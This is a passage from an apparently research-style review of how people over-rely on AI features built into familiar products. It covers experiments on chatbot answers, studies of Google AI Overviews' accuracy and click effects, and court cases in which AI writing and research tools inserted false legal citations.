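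People who visited more ordinary web pages were no more accurate. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people had already seen the chatbot's answer and took one agreeing source as enough. The questions were also hard to check because the researchers had chosen ones on which sources conflict, so a single page might not have revealed the error. One question asked which country has the most forest per person. The right answer at the time was Suriname, but many sources name French Guiana, which is a territory of France.

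For this reason, the study only partly tests the effect of easy checking. It also had no group for whom checking was slow, so it can't show how many errors the button prevented. The people who agreed to install the extension may not be typical, since most of those who started the survey left when asked to install it.

Scepticism about the chatbot did little to help people tell its wrong answers from its right ones. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot had about 15% of the odds of accepting a wrong answer that other people had, and about 21% of the odds of accepting a right one. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had poor resolution, because it fell almost as much when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong.

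Participants also had about twice the odds of agreeing with the chatbot's wrong answers when it was friendly. The friendly version, shown to half of them, used emojis and began with "Amazing question!" Since friendliness is not evidence of accuracy, a host product's pleasant design could presumably influence users in a similar way, even if the product doesn't have a good record.

### Scrutiny in real conversations

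Outside experiments, people can seldom check an answer with one click. Biswas and Lin searched chatbot replies for phrases that appeal to an authority, such as "research" or "experts". Among replies that made a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9% contained such a phrase, but only 1.33% contained a web address. After an allowance for false matches in the search, appeals to authority were still about 16 times as common as web addresses, though the saved conversations may have lost some links.

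Scrutiny was concentrated, as in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. Biswas and Lin looked at 18,847 conversations that had at least five replies of this kind. In the most sceptical tenth, users asked for support or disputed the answer at least 70.6% of the time, compared with 28.7% overall. These conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) than in writing (5.2%), even though people can run code to test it and often have no quick way to test a paragraph.

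The wording of a reply only weakly predicted whether the user would question it. Biswas and Lin scored their predictions on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on features of the reply scored 0.55, while those based on the topic, the purpose of the conversation and how far it had gone scored 0.59. Users' habits might explain some of the remaining variation, but the data don't link conversations to individual users. A run of bad answers would also make a user seem sceptical.

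### Less time and more reason to check

If effort matters, people should accept more wrong answers when they are short of time and fewer when they have more to gain from being right. Shaw and Nave tested both predictions in later experiments with the same kind of questions.

In the second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot on all but one question, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per question. The deadline made thinking harder. On the question without the chatbot, 32.6% of the people with a deadline were right, compared with 46.9% of the others. But the people with a deadline followed the chatbot's wrong answers no more often than the others (72.3% compared with 74.6%), and they didn't open the chat more often.

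This is weak evidence against a simple version of the effort view. People with a deadline also followed the chatbot's right answers less often (67.4% compared with 80.3%), perhaps because some ran out of time to type an answer. If so, the deadline may have hidden an increase in over-reliance. People without a deadline were already accepting three-quarters of the wrong answers, so few of them can have used the extra time to check.

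In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. They also learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also followed its right answers more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones as well as more suspicious.

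Even so, they accepted more than half of the wrong answers. It's unclear whether the money or the feedback did more, since the same people received both. Two other results suggest it was the feedback. Jones and colleagues' students learned from an assistant's mistakes only when they found out the right answers, and The Next Web reports that monetary incentives barely helped in Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro's study. But money may fail with film trivia because a person who doesn't remember the colour of a uniform can't work it out by trying harder.

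## What people do with AI summaries in search engines

Google's AI Overviews are short answers, written by a version of the company's Gemini language model, that usually appear above the links on a results page. Researchers have measured them more thoroughly than any other embedded AI feature. Google Search is also one of the most familiar software products, and researchers were asking whether people trusted it too much long before it included generated text.

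### Trust in Google's ranking

*In Google we trust*, by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007), is the best-known of these older studies. It tracked the eye movements of American college students during ten search tasks. One group saw Google's results in the usual order, another saw the top two swapped, and a third saw all ten in reverse order. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the descriptions of those links were less relevant than others on the page. Students who got the worse pages looked harder but still didn't do as well.

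Pan and colleagues took this as evidence that the students trusted Google to put the best results first. The students could also have been saving effort, since starting at the top and clicking the first plausible link is the quickest way through a list.

Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment in 2016 with 25 students at a German university and a new set of tasks (*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*). Students who saw the results in reverse order looked at the page for 37.6 seconds on average, compared with 16.5 seconds for the usual order. Position still influenced where students looked, but they chose what to click by relevance. Each group had only eight or nine students, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it does suggest that people can cope with a bad ranking by spending another 20 seconds comparing links, because the better ones are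 still on the page. A reader who doubts an AI summary has only one text to look at and must go elsewhere on the page to check it.

### How often summaries appear

Four studies have measured how often people see a summary, with very different results. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) ran 11,372 English queries taken from collections of real searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, recorded a month of browsing by 900 American adults. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) recorded two weeks of searches by American Chrome users. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) took 55,393 queries from Google's lists of trending searches.

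| Study | Searches | Period | Share with an AI summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Aral | Collected queries, run as if from the US | Oct–Nov 2024 | 42% |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Panel members' own searches | March 2025 | 18% |
| Agarwal and Sen | Chrome users' own searches | Jan–Feb 2026 | 42% |
| Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery | Trending queries | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |

Differences in the queries probably explain much of the gap. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found summaries on 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and on 9.5% of the rest. Their overall figure of 13.7% implies that about one trending query in 13 was a question. Topic matters as well. In Li and Aral's collection, 51% of health queries produced a summary, compared with 5% of shopping queries.

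### How often the sources support them

Google says its summaries are generally free of the fabrications found in other language-model products, because the model works from web pages the search engine has retrieved. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery tested this by breaking the summaries into 98,020 claims and comparing each with the pages it cited. They found that 11.0% lacked support. The cited pages conflicted with 4.1% of claims and, as far as the researchers' software could read them, did not address another 7.0%.

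These rates measure whether claims match their sources, so they can include true claims that the sources don't mention and leave out false claims repeated from the sources. The 7.0% may also be too high because the software could not retrieve all the text on every page. The 4.1% is the safer estimate of how often a summary misreports what it cites.

Small error rates per claim add up over a whole summary. The 55,393 queries produced about 7,600 summaries. If the 98,020 claims came from all of them, each summary had on average about 13 claims, of which 1.4 lacked support and 0.5 conflicted with the source. Fewer than half of the summaries may contain a conflict, because some may contain several.

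The sites that the summaries cited were more credible on average than those in the ordinary results beside them, but a source's credibility had little to do with whether the summary reported it correctly. A reader who recognises a good newspaper among the citations therefore still knows little about whether the summary is accurate. Nearly 30% of the cited sites did not appear on the first page of results, so readers who check only the ordinary results may miss some of the summary's sources.

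Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery add that many of the more than 2 billion people who see these summaries may not realise that a machine wrote them. They did not measure this, but the possibility affects how to interpret the largest experiment on trust in AI summaries.

### The same words under two labels

Li and Aral ran that experiment in March and April 2024, when Google still called the feature Search Generative Experience. They recruited 4,927 US adults through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and roughly matched the sample to the population on age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant read answers copied word for word from Google's AI summaries. The answers covered nine questions, such as whether gun control leads to more or less crime and how often adults need vaccines.

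Li and Aral told one group of 814 people that generative AI had written the answers. They showed another group of 842 the same text in the layout Google uses for featured snippets, which are passages taken from web pages, and told them that generative AI had not written it. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on 7-point scales, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into one trust score. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

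People who believed that AI had not written the answers trusted them more, but only by 0.043 points, equivalent to one rating in 23 rising by a point. They were also more willing to share the answers, by 0.141 points, equivalent to about one rating in seven rising by a point.

The trust gap may be due to chance. Each person rated nine answers, but the main analysis treated all the ratings as if they came from different people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. In a stricter test, Li and Aral randomly shuffled participants among the groups 500 times to see how big a gap would arise by chance. A trust gap of 0.043 or more appeared in 27% of the shuffles. A sharing gap as large as the real one appeared in only 2.4%, so the sharing result is firmer.

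Both groups saw what looked like a Google page, but people were less willing to pass on the same text when the label led them to think AI had written it. They must therefore have treated the AI feature differently from the rest of the page. This counts against the simplest version of trust transfer, in which people extend their trust in Google to everything on the page.

It counts less against Stewart's theory, which predicts that less trust transfers when people see a feature as unlike its host product, and an AI label encourages them to see it that way. The tiny trust gap could even mean that most of people's trust in Google carried over. The experiment can't show whether it did, because no group read the answers on an unfamiliar search engine.

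Participants also had an advantage over ordinary users because the researchers told them where the text came from. On a real results page, the only clue may be a small icon and the words "AI Overview". People who overlook these are in the same position as the group that believed AI had not written the text, and would presumably trust the summary like any other Google snippet.

Two of the nine answers contained errors that Li and Aral had not planned. The answer on fighting inflation recommended more government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation. The answer on vaccines gave a narrower age range for a booster than the article it cited. The AI label clearly lowered trust only on the topic of inflation. It may have prompted a few people to read that answer more critically, or this may be a coincidence, since the label had no such effect on trust in the vaccine answer.

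### References, highlighting and explanations

The other four groups in the experiment also knew that AI had written the answers, but each saw something extra. The table compares every group with the people who saw the plain AI answers.

| What the group saw | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Same text, described as not written by AI | +0.043 | +0.141 |
| Clickable references | +0.091 | +0.121 |
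| Highlighting of uncertain statements | −0.157 | −0.179 |
| Explanation of how the feature works | −0.011 | +0.011 |
| Share of users who found such answers helpful | +0.018 | +0.022 |

References raised trust about twice as much as the claim that no AI was involved, and this result held under the stricter test. They raised trust more among people without a college degree. Li and Aral replaced one reference in some randomly chosen answers with a bad one, usually a broken link but sometimes a working link to an irrelevant page. Trust in these answers was only 0.021 points lower than in answers with sound references, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

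People spent about six seconds longer on each answer with references. But even those who got a bad reference in their first answer, when they were looking most carefully, trusted that answer no less. Only one reference in each answer was bad, so they had to click the right link to find out, and they had nothing at stake. Still, the experiment suggests that a reference can reassure people who never open it, which matters when the cited page conflicts with the summary.

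By contrast, highlighting lowered trust. Li and Aral marked statements in green if they had valid references and in orange if other web pages contradicted them. Trust was 0.338 points lower for answers with only orange than for answers with both colours, which is enough to account for most of the overall drop. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but nobody saw an answer with only green, so the experiment can't show what a sign of high confidence does by itself. The group with highlighting also spent five seconds less on each answer, so the warnings don't seem to have made them read more carefully.

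The explanation was a short text, adapted from Google's own, that listed the feature's strengths and weaknesses. It made no difference on average, although it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. One reason may be its reassuring claim that the search engine "significantly" reduced the errors of language models.

Li and Aral also argue that trust predicts behaviour, because people who trusted the AI answers more spent less time on them. But the relationship is very weak. An extra point of trust went with about one second less on a page where people typically spent 50 seconds, and trust accounted for only 0.1% of the variation in time. More trusting participants also clicked more, but the count covered every click on the page, including those needed to fill in the ratings.

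### Clicks on the sources

People doing their own searches check sources even less than Li and Aral's survey participants did. Chapekis and colleagues found that people clicked on a source cited in an AI summary in only about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They also ended their browsing session, which meant leaving the browser for at least five seconds, after 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without.

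The researchers counted only the first three sources in each summary. They collected the results pages in April 2025, up to six weeks after the searches, so some people may have seen a different page. The comparison is also between different kinds of searches, because summaries tend to appear on questions, and a question may need fewer clicks than a search for a place to buy shoes. The differences remained when Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the wording of the query and each person's habits, but a randomised experiment can deal with this problem better.

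For a randomized experiment, Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 people who agreed to install a Chrome extension. They assigned 396 at random to use Google as normal. For another 374, the extension removed every AI summary before it appeared and moved the links up to fill the gap.

When a search triggered a summary, people who saw it clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search on average, compared with 0.61 times for people whose summaries were hidden. The share of searches that ended without such a click was 72% with the summary and 54% without it. The two groups behaved alike on searches that never triggered a summary, which is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference. In a later account with updated figures, Agarwal and Sen report that clicks fell by 39.8% and that links inside the summaries received only about 8% of all clicks.

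Of every 100 searches with a summary, 72 ended without a click. The summary was responsible for 18 of these, and the other 54 would have ended that way without it. Headline figures for "zero-click" searches also include searches that would have ended without a click anyway. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that as many as 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a visit to an outside site. In Agarwal and Sen's data, about half of the searches that triggered no summary ended that way too.

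*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates that AI Overviews cut traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%, using articles in other languages as a comparison. Something else may have changed for the English articles at the same time, a problem Agarwal and Sen avoid by using random assignment. But the Wikipedia study covers hundreds of thousands of articles and the feature's actual launch, so the two studies support each other.

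### Why people rarely click

People might skip the sources because they trust the summary too much, because it met their need, or because they had doubts but found checking too much trouble. The 1% figure is consistent with any of these reasons.

Agarwal and Sen asked people beforehand how much they trusted AI-generated information. While summaries were visible, the more trusting half clicked about 0.10 fewer times per search than the less trusting half. With the summaries hidden, the gap was only 0.02. This is consistent with trust keeping people from clicking, but the change in the gap could be due to chance. The same comparison for comfort with AI tools was clearer, with a gap of 0.14 when summaries were visible and 0.01 when they were hidden. Agarwal and Sen suggest that people who are comfortable with AI get more out of the summaries, though comfort could also include a good deal of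 trust.

After two weeks, people with and without the summaries were equally satisfied with Google and gave similar ratings to the quality of its information and how easy it was to find. This suggests that the summaries didn't meet people's needs better than links do or save them much effort, though ratings of Google as a whole may not be sensitive enough to detect a few saved clicks.

The summary's effect on clicks depended heavily on its position. When it was at the top of the page, people clicked 0.32 times per search, compared with 0.60 when it was hidden. Hiding it made almost no difference when it was lower down (0.68 against 0.69). This seems to reflect effort and attention more than trust, since people who trusted the summaries could have scrolled down to them. However, Google decides where the summary goes, and may put it lower on searches where people would click on results anyway.

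An experiment could separate the three explanations by making some summaries wrong and asking people right after the search what the answer was and how sure they were. Agarwal and Sen's extension can already change a results page without people noticing, so this would be feasible, provided the researchers corrected any false information afterwards.

| Reason for not clicking | When the summary is wrong | How sure people are of a wrong answer | When a mistake would cost them more |
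|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced trust | They still don't click | Very sure | Few more clicks |
| Need already met | They notice it doesn't fit and click | Not sure | Few more clicks |
| Saved effort | They still don't click | Not sure | More clicks |

The middle row describes someone who can recognise the right answer, such as a person trying to remember an actor's name. Most people will have different reasons on different searches, so the experiment would have to cover many kinds of question. It would show little without wrong summaries, because a person with misplaced trust and a person whose need was met behave the same way when the summary is right.

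Existing figures allow a rough estimate of the harm from lost clicks. Out of 1,000 searches with a summary, 180 lose a click that would otherwise have happened. If a person takes one claim away from each summary and 4.1% of those claims conflict with their sources, then in about 7 of those 180 searches the person leaves with a claim that the cited page contradicts. Even if they had clicked, they might not have chosen the page that would have corrected them. The rate is low for one person, but it would add up to a large number of errors across the feature's 2 billion users.

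### Changed opinions

Clicks don't measure what people believe when they leave the page. To study those beliefs, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people imitation results pages on four publicly debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed the topic's benefits, others had one that stressed its harms, and a control group saw no summary. The researchers also varied whether the summary was at the top or in the middle of the page.

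The summaries shifted people's attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation towards whichever side the summary favoured. Summaries about harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but any such effect from summaries about benefits was too small to be sure of. A summary at the top changed attitudes somewhat more than one in the middle, but had no clear extra effect on intentions or policy support.

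The summaries about benefits had more influence on the attitudes and intentions of people who trusted AI more, and no reliable influence on those with low trust. For summaries about harms, trust made no difference to attitudes but did affect intentions and policy support. People who knew little about a topic were also easier to persuade of its benefits. The trust results are better evidence for the role of trust than anything in the click data, although the researchers did not assign people's trust at random.

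Xu, Dash and colleagues did not test whether people accepted errors, and changing one's mind after reading an accurate summary is sensible. The control group also had less to read, so a human-written summary might have been just as persuasive.

### Placement, and influence that people don't notice

Amazon also puts AI summaries of customer reviews on its product pages. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to imagine buying four items for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after seeing either the AI summary or some customer reviews, and a third time after seeing the other. The researchers edited real AI summaries to make a positive and a negative version of each, so the summary and the reviews sometimes disagreed.

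What people read first influenced their opinion most. An AI summary had more influence when it came before the reviews than after them, whereas reviews had a similar influence in either position and could undo the effect of a summary. When the two disagreed, people sided more with the reviews. People consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, but the summaries sometimes influenced their judgements more, which Wang and colleagues call unrecognised reliance. This is a reason to be careful with surveys in which people say they don't pay much attention to AI summaries.

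Participants here had to read both sources, and the second gave them a chance to correct the first, but search engine users can stop after the summary. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, found that the top left of a results page attracts the most attention, as it did before AI summaries. People in their laboratory engaged more with the generated text than with the links, though they still looked at the links much as usual.

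The layout of the host product therefore matters, whatever people think of the company behind it. People have long read search results from the top out of habit, so a summary placed there benefits. The habit may have started as trust in Google's ranking, as Pan and colleagues believed, but it can now continue without conscious trust.

### People who skip the summaries

Not everyone reads AI summaries. Wardle, Urbani and Wang's *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* describes a study from the summer and autumn of 2024 in which 27 people searched for health information while thinking aloud. They used Google, ChatGPT and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa to look up whether the herb St John's wort works for depression, and then to look up a health question of their own.

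About a third of them commented on the AI Overviews, and five said they skipped them. Most of those who read them had doubts, often about the lack of sources. One person scrolled past the summary because they remembered Google's AI telling people to eat three rocks a day. Nobody reported ending their search at the summary.

This seems to contradict the browsing data, in which people shown a summary were more likely to stop. The circumstances of the study could explain the difference. Wardle and colleagues sat next to their participants and asked whether they trusted what they saw, which would make most people more careful. The questions were about health, and participants said they checked more when the problem was serious. They were acquaintances of the researchers or people met through loose connections, and 20 of the 27 had a university degree. The feature had only just come out, so they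 may have given it more scrutiny than they would now.

The interviews are better evidence of how people check information than of how often they do. About half of the participants said they trusted information partly because it matched something they had already seen or heard. Agreement between sources is a reasonable test if the sources are independent. But an AI summary draws on web pages, so it may agree with a page further down the results because both rely on the same source. If both repeat a mistake from that source, the agreement makes the summary seem more credible.

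Distrust also did not stop people from using AI tools. More than half said they would use information they doubted as a starting point for further searching. That is sensible if they do search further, but the 1% figure from Chapekis and colleagues suggests that people often don't, at least when it comes to the cited sources.

### Search engines and the three views

Li and Aral's participants and Wardle and colleagues' interviewees treated the AI feature as separate from Google, but only after someone had drawn their attention to it. Nobody did this for Agarwal and Sen's participants. After two weeks, more than 95% of them said they had noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure, including the people whose summaries had disappeared from about four in ten searches. People who don't notice that a feature has gone probably weren't keeping track of how often it was right. Most searches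 don't trigger a summary, so someone could fail to notice its absence and still have an opinion of it, but this is the best evidence so far that ordinary users don't judge it separately from Google.

They would also have little evidence for judging it. Agarwal and Sen's users made about 98 searches in two weeks, and about 41 of those would have shown a summary. If a person opens a cited source after 1% of summaries, and 4.1% of the claims they check conflict with the source, they will find a conflict about once in 2,400 summaries, or less than once every two years. Clicks on ordinary results might also expose errors, but even if every one of those clicks checked a claim in the summary, the person would find a mistake only about once every three months. The feature's makers would replace the underlying model long before the person could form a fair opinion of it.

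The evidence for trust transfer is mostly indirect. If people extend their trust in Google to whatever appears on its page, that would fit both the students' preference for its top results and the tiny difference that the AI label made to trust. But none of these studies tested this by showing people the same summary under an unfamiliar name. Trust in AI generally, which isn't specific to Google, better predicted whom the summaries persuaded.

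Effort and attention best explain how people behave on real results pages. People clicked less only when the summary was at the top, and they didn't find searching any harder without it. But effort can't be the whole explanation, because Li and Aral's participants trusted answers more when they had references, even bad ones. Someone who was only saving effort would have no reason to trust an answer more because of links they hadn't opened. People seem to treat a reference as if it were a check, which makes actually checking the answer look unnecessary.

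## What goes wrong in writing, legal and medical software

Lawyers and doctors can lose much more from an AI error than someone looking up an actor's name, and their professions expect them to check what they sign. Their mistakes with AI are also better documented than mistakes in a search. When a brief cites a case that doesn't exist, the other side or the judge may look it up, and the lawyer then has to explain in writing how the citation got there.

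### A lawyer who wanted better sentences

In October 2025, a lawyer at the American firm Buchalter filed a brief in a federal court in Oregon. His client, the Green Building Initiative, had defeated counterclaims and wanted its legal fees paid before the rest of the case was decided. The brief cited two cases to show that federal courts consistently allow this. According to ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame*, the judge called one "totally fake" and the other "almost real", because a case with that name existed, but in a state court.

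Buchalter's *Response to Order to Show Cause by Plaintiff and Plaintiff's Counsel* (2025) gives the lawyer's account. He did his research on Westlaw, a long-established database of court decisions, and added some of what he found to his draft. He then pasted parts of the draft into Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and asked it to improve the writing. Copilot added the two cases, and he pasted the result back without reviewing it.

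*Hallucinated Citations Created When Using Generative AI*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes his declaration to the court. He wrote that he "never expected Copilot to insert any case citations", and that he was rushing because he was travelling due to a relative's terminal illness.

He already knew that generative AI invents cases, and told the court that this was why he didn't use it for research, apart from experimenting with Westlaw's own AI tool. His firm banned AI products it had not approved, and required lawyers to tell their supervisors when they used AI and to confirm the accuracy of everything it produced. In the blog's reading, he never connected these warnings with what he thought of as editing.

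The false citations also looked plausible. *Page v. Parsons* is a real Oregon decision that lawyers often cite in this kind of dispute. The lawyer said this was one reason he hadn't noticed the addition, while his firm argued that it would have helped him notice if he had read the brief properly. Both could be true, since a familiar name is easy to skim past, but a careful reader might have seen that the citation named the wrong court. The legal argument was plausible too, and Buchalter later found a genuine 2009 case in which a judge had awarded fees years before the dispute ended.

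A colleague at the firm received the draft before it was filed and didn't check the citations. He had worked with the lawyer for more than two years and had found his work reliable. His trust in the lawyer's research was reasonable, but he didn't know that Copilot had rewritten part of the brief, so he also trusted text the lawyer hadn't written. The nurse who mistakes an AI summary for an ordinary page of the medical record is in the same position.

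In Simon (2025), *Order Resolving Order to Show Cause*, the judge imposed no formal sanctions. He was satisfied with what the firm had done or proposed, which included writing off its fees for the brief, providing more training and donating $5,000 to legal aid.

The lawyer moved his text between Word and Copilot by hand, so this is not quite a case of an AI feature inside a familiar product, and Word's reputation may have played no part. He seems to have come to Copilot with an idea of what editing software does.

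### Expecting the wrong job

The three views of over-reliance mostly concern how accurate people think a system is. The lawyer, if his account is right, was mistaken about what the system might do. He distrusted generative AI's accuracy on case law, but his distrust didn't protect him because he didn't think he was asking about case law.

Spelling and grammar checkers have been part of word processors for decades, and they change the wording without adding sources. Users learn that an editing tool may misplace a comma but won't change the facts. Copilot does the same job by composing a new version of the passage, which can include anything such a passage usually contains, such as citations in a legal brief.

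Someone who overestimates a tool's accuracy will check less, while someone who is wrong about what the tool does may check quite carefully, but only for awkward sentences and changes of meaning. Such a user puts the chance of the tool adding a false case at zero, so by the earlier calculation about when to check, no loss is large enough to make looking for one worthwhile. That could explain why a lawyer whose reputation was at stake skipped a check that would have taken minutes.

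It could also explain why accuracy warnings don't always help. When someone asks a tool to polish a paragraph and sees a notice that AI-generated content may be incorrect, they can easily read it as a warning only about the wording.

Microsoft's help page for Excel's COPILOT function was closer to the right kind of warning, because it named the tasks the function was unsuitable for. But users had to read the help page to learn this. In the sheet, COPILOT was one more formula, and people are used to formulas that calculate. A user who asked it for a total would be making much the same mistake as the lawyer, expecting a text generator to work like the functions around it.

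This is a kind of trust transfer, but people carry over a belief about a type of tool and don't need to trust a particular company. It could happen even with an editing program from an unknown firm.

Judging each feature separately wouldn't prevent this mistake either. The lawyer did that, distrusting AI for research and accepting it for editing. But a language model can invent a case while rewriting a paragraph, just as it can when someone asks it for cases.

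Buchalter's response describes a similar case, in which a Massachusetts lawyer used ChatGPT to check the spelling, grammar and formatting of her court papers and said she didn't know that it had changed anything else. In a Florida case, Copilot inserted false quotations when a lawyer used it, by his own account, only for editing. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucination Stemming from Contract Lawyer's Research* (2025) mentions an expert's declaration that contained an incorrect citation after a lawyer used AI to format it.

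### Excuses offered to judges

All of these accounts come from people who were in trouble and had a reason to choose the most forgivable explanation. A lawyer who admits to researching with a chatbot admits to ignoring a well-known risk, while one who only wanted better grammar sounds unlucky. Buchalter made the grammar explanation its first argument for leniency. The judge didn't say in his order whether he believed it, and the Volokh Conspiracy's author found it plausible but couldn't vouch for it.

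In a Washington, DC case in July 2025, a lawyer's brief opposing a request to postpone a trial cited nine cases, and all nine citations were wrong. Law360's *Atty Sanctioned For 'Reckless' AI Use In DC FCA Case* (2025) reports that he first suspected two AI-powered writing tools, Grammarly and ProWritingAid, of inserting the errors, which made the errors sound like an editing problem. He also said that Lexis+ AI, a feature of the legal database Lexis, had failed to catch them.

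The lawyer's account had changed by the time of the sanctions order in *Smith v. Athena Construction Group, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). According to the order, he had used an AI legal research tool to find the authorities and had copied them into the brief along with the tool's descriptions of them. He thought that either he had put quotation marks around the descriptions by mistake or the tool had presented them as quotations. He hadn't checked any of it. The judge called this reckless and ordered him to pay the other side's costs for two filings.

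The lawyer's first account wasn't necessarily dishonest, because he or she may still have been working out what had happened. But anyone who read only that account would have counted the case as evidence about grammar checkers, while the updated account makes it mainly a case about research. The Oregon lawyer's story is simple and, as far as the court papers show, consistent.

404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* quotes a Washington lawyer, apparently the same one, who had switched to Lexis and its AI product the previous summer after 20 years with Westlaw. He said he had "never had a problem or issue using this tool" and would have recommended it. He seems to have judged the feature by its own record, but if he never checked the citations, a year without problems showed only that nobody had complained.

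An Alabama case is a plainer example of overestimating a tool's accuracy. On 10 October 2025, a federal judge fined a court-appointed defence lawyer $5,000 for a motion that cited non-existent cases. The lawyer had used Ghostwriter Legal, a plug-in for Microsoft Word. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that summarises court orders on AI, reports that he believed it was a "reliable research program", although he knew that ChatGPT and similar tools could invent cases. So he knowingly used the plug-in for research and thought that a product made for lawyers would not invent cases.

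The lawyer's client, who was facing drug charges, told the court he had lost confidence in him. According to Fox News' *Federal judge fines, reprimands lawyer who used AI to draft court filings*, the judge wrote that small fines and reprimands were clearly not enough to stop lawyers from doing this.

Other excuses in the 404 Media collection fit the view that effort and attention matter most. Lawyers blamed a three-day deadline, illness, bereavement and an internet failure on the night a filing was due. Most often they blamed their assistants. People also make such excuses to win sympathy, so the excuses are weak evidence of how often time pressure is the cause.

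### What the count of cases leaves out

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI had made up. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, with about 90% of the decisions from that year. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal software company, reports that the database listed 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

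The number of known cases therefore tripled in less than ten months. More lawyers may have been using AI, and judges may have become quicker to recognise and write about its errors, so the increase doesn't show that lawyers had become more careless. But it suggests that awareness of the problem hasn't been enough to stop it. Pfefferkorn makes the same point about court orders, ethics opinions and training courses in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*

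The database also can't show how often lawyers miss AI errors, because nobody has counted all the false citations that AI tools produced, including those that lawyers deleted before filing. Court decisions also leave out false citations that no judge or opponent noticed, and those that a court noticed but didn't write about.

The number of court decisions about false citations doesn't by itself show how often lawyers over-rely on AI tools. Suppose the tools put false citations into 200,000 draft briefs. If lawyers caught 99% of them and judges wrote about all the rest, there would be 2,000 decisions. There would also be 2,000 if lawyers caught only half and judges wrote about 2% of the rest. The rate of over-reliance would be 1% in the first case and 50% in the second.

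Even the product involved is often uncertain. Charlotin's database has a column for the AI tool, but a May 2026 entry for a California lawyer lists only "Implied". A New York lawyer quoted by 404 Media blamed "Westlaw supported by Google Co-Pilot", although Copilot belongs to Microsoft. If lawyers can't name the tool they used, the database is poor evidence of whether AI inside a familiar product is more dangerous than a separate chatbot.

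### AI inside the legal databases

Westlaw and Lexis are a clearer test of what happens when a trusted product gains a generative feature. Lawyers rely on these databases for accurate copies of real decisions. The new features search the databases and write an answer or a draft from what they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

The companies present this link as a reason to trust their tools. LexisNexis (2025) says its AI is grounded in the world's most authoritative collection of legal material and was not adapted from a consumer chatbot. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, is more cautious and says no generative AI tool will be accurate all the time.

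A legal research tool that draws on a collection of real cases should invent fewer of them, but it can still misreport a real case, just as an AI Overview can misreport a good newspaper. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. The makers have updated their tools since those tests, so the rates may not match those of current versions, but they are evidence that a trusted database didn't solve the problem.

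At those rates, a lawyer who asked five questions would have had a 61% to 86% chance of getting at least one bad answer, if the errors were independent. A lawyer who trusted the AI's answers as much as the underlying database would have been far too confident.

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a case before the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, a court-appointed lawyer with a 40-year career appealed a client's sentence for drug crimes. A member of his staff uploaded case documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, which produced a first draft of the brief, and the lawyer worked on it for six hours. The brief he filed contained three quotations that do not appear in the sources it cited. It also said that the court had reversed a harsher sentencing calculation in an earlier case, when the court had upheld it.

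The evidence here goes beyond the lawyer's excuse. The judges became suspicious because the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results", and they checked the quotations against the sources before he explained anything. He then admitted that the AI had produced the errors.

All the authorities he cited were real, so a lawyer who had heard that AI invents cases and checked only that each one existed would have found nothing wrong. Finding these errors required reading the decisions. The six hours also make it hard to blame everything on a lack of effort. He spent time adding to the draft, and he told the court that he hadn't verified it adequately. This resembles the life-support experiment, in which most of the people who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened the readings that contradicted it, although he may not have opened the decisions at all.

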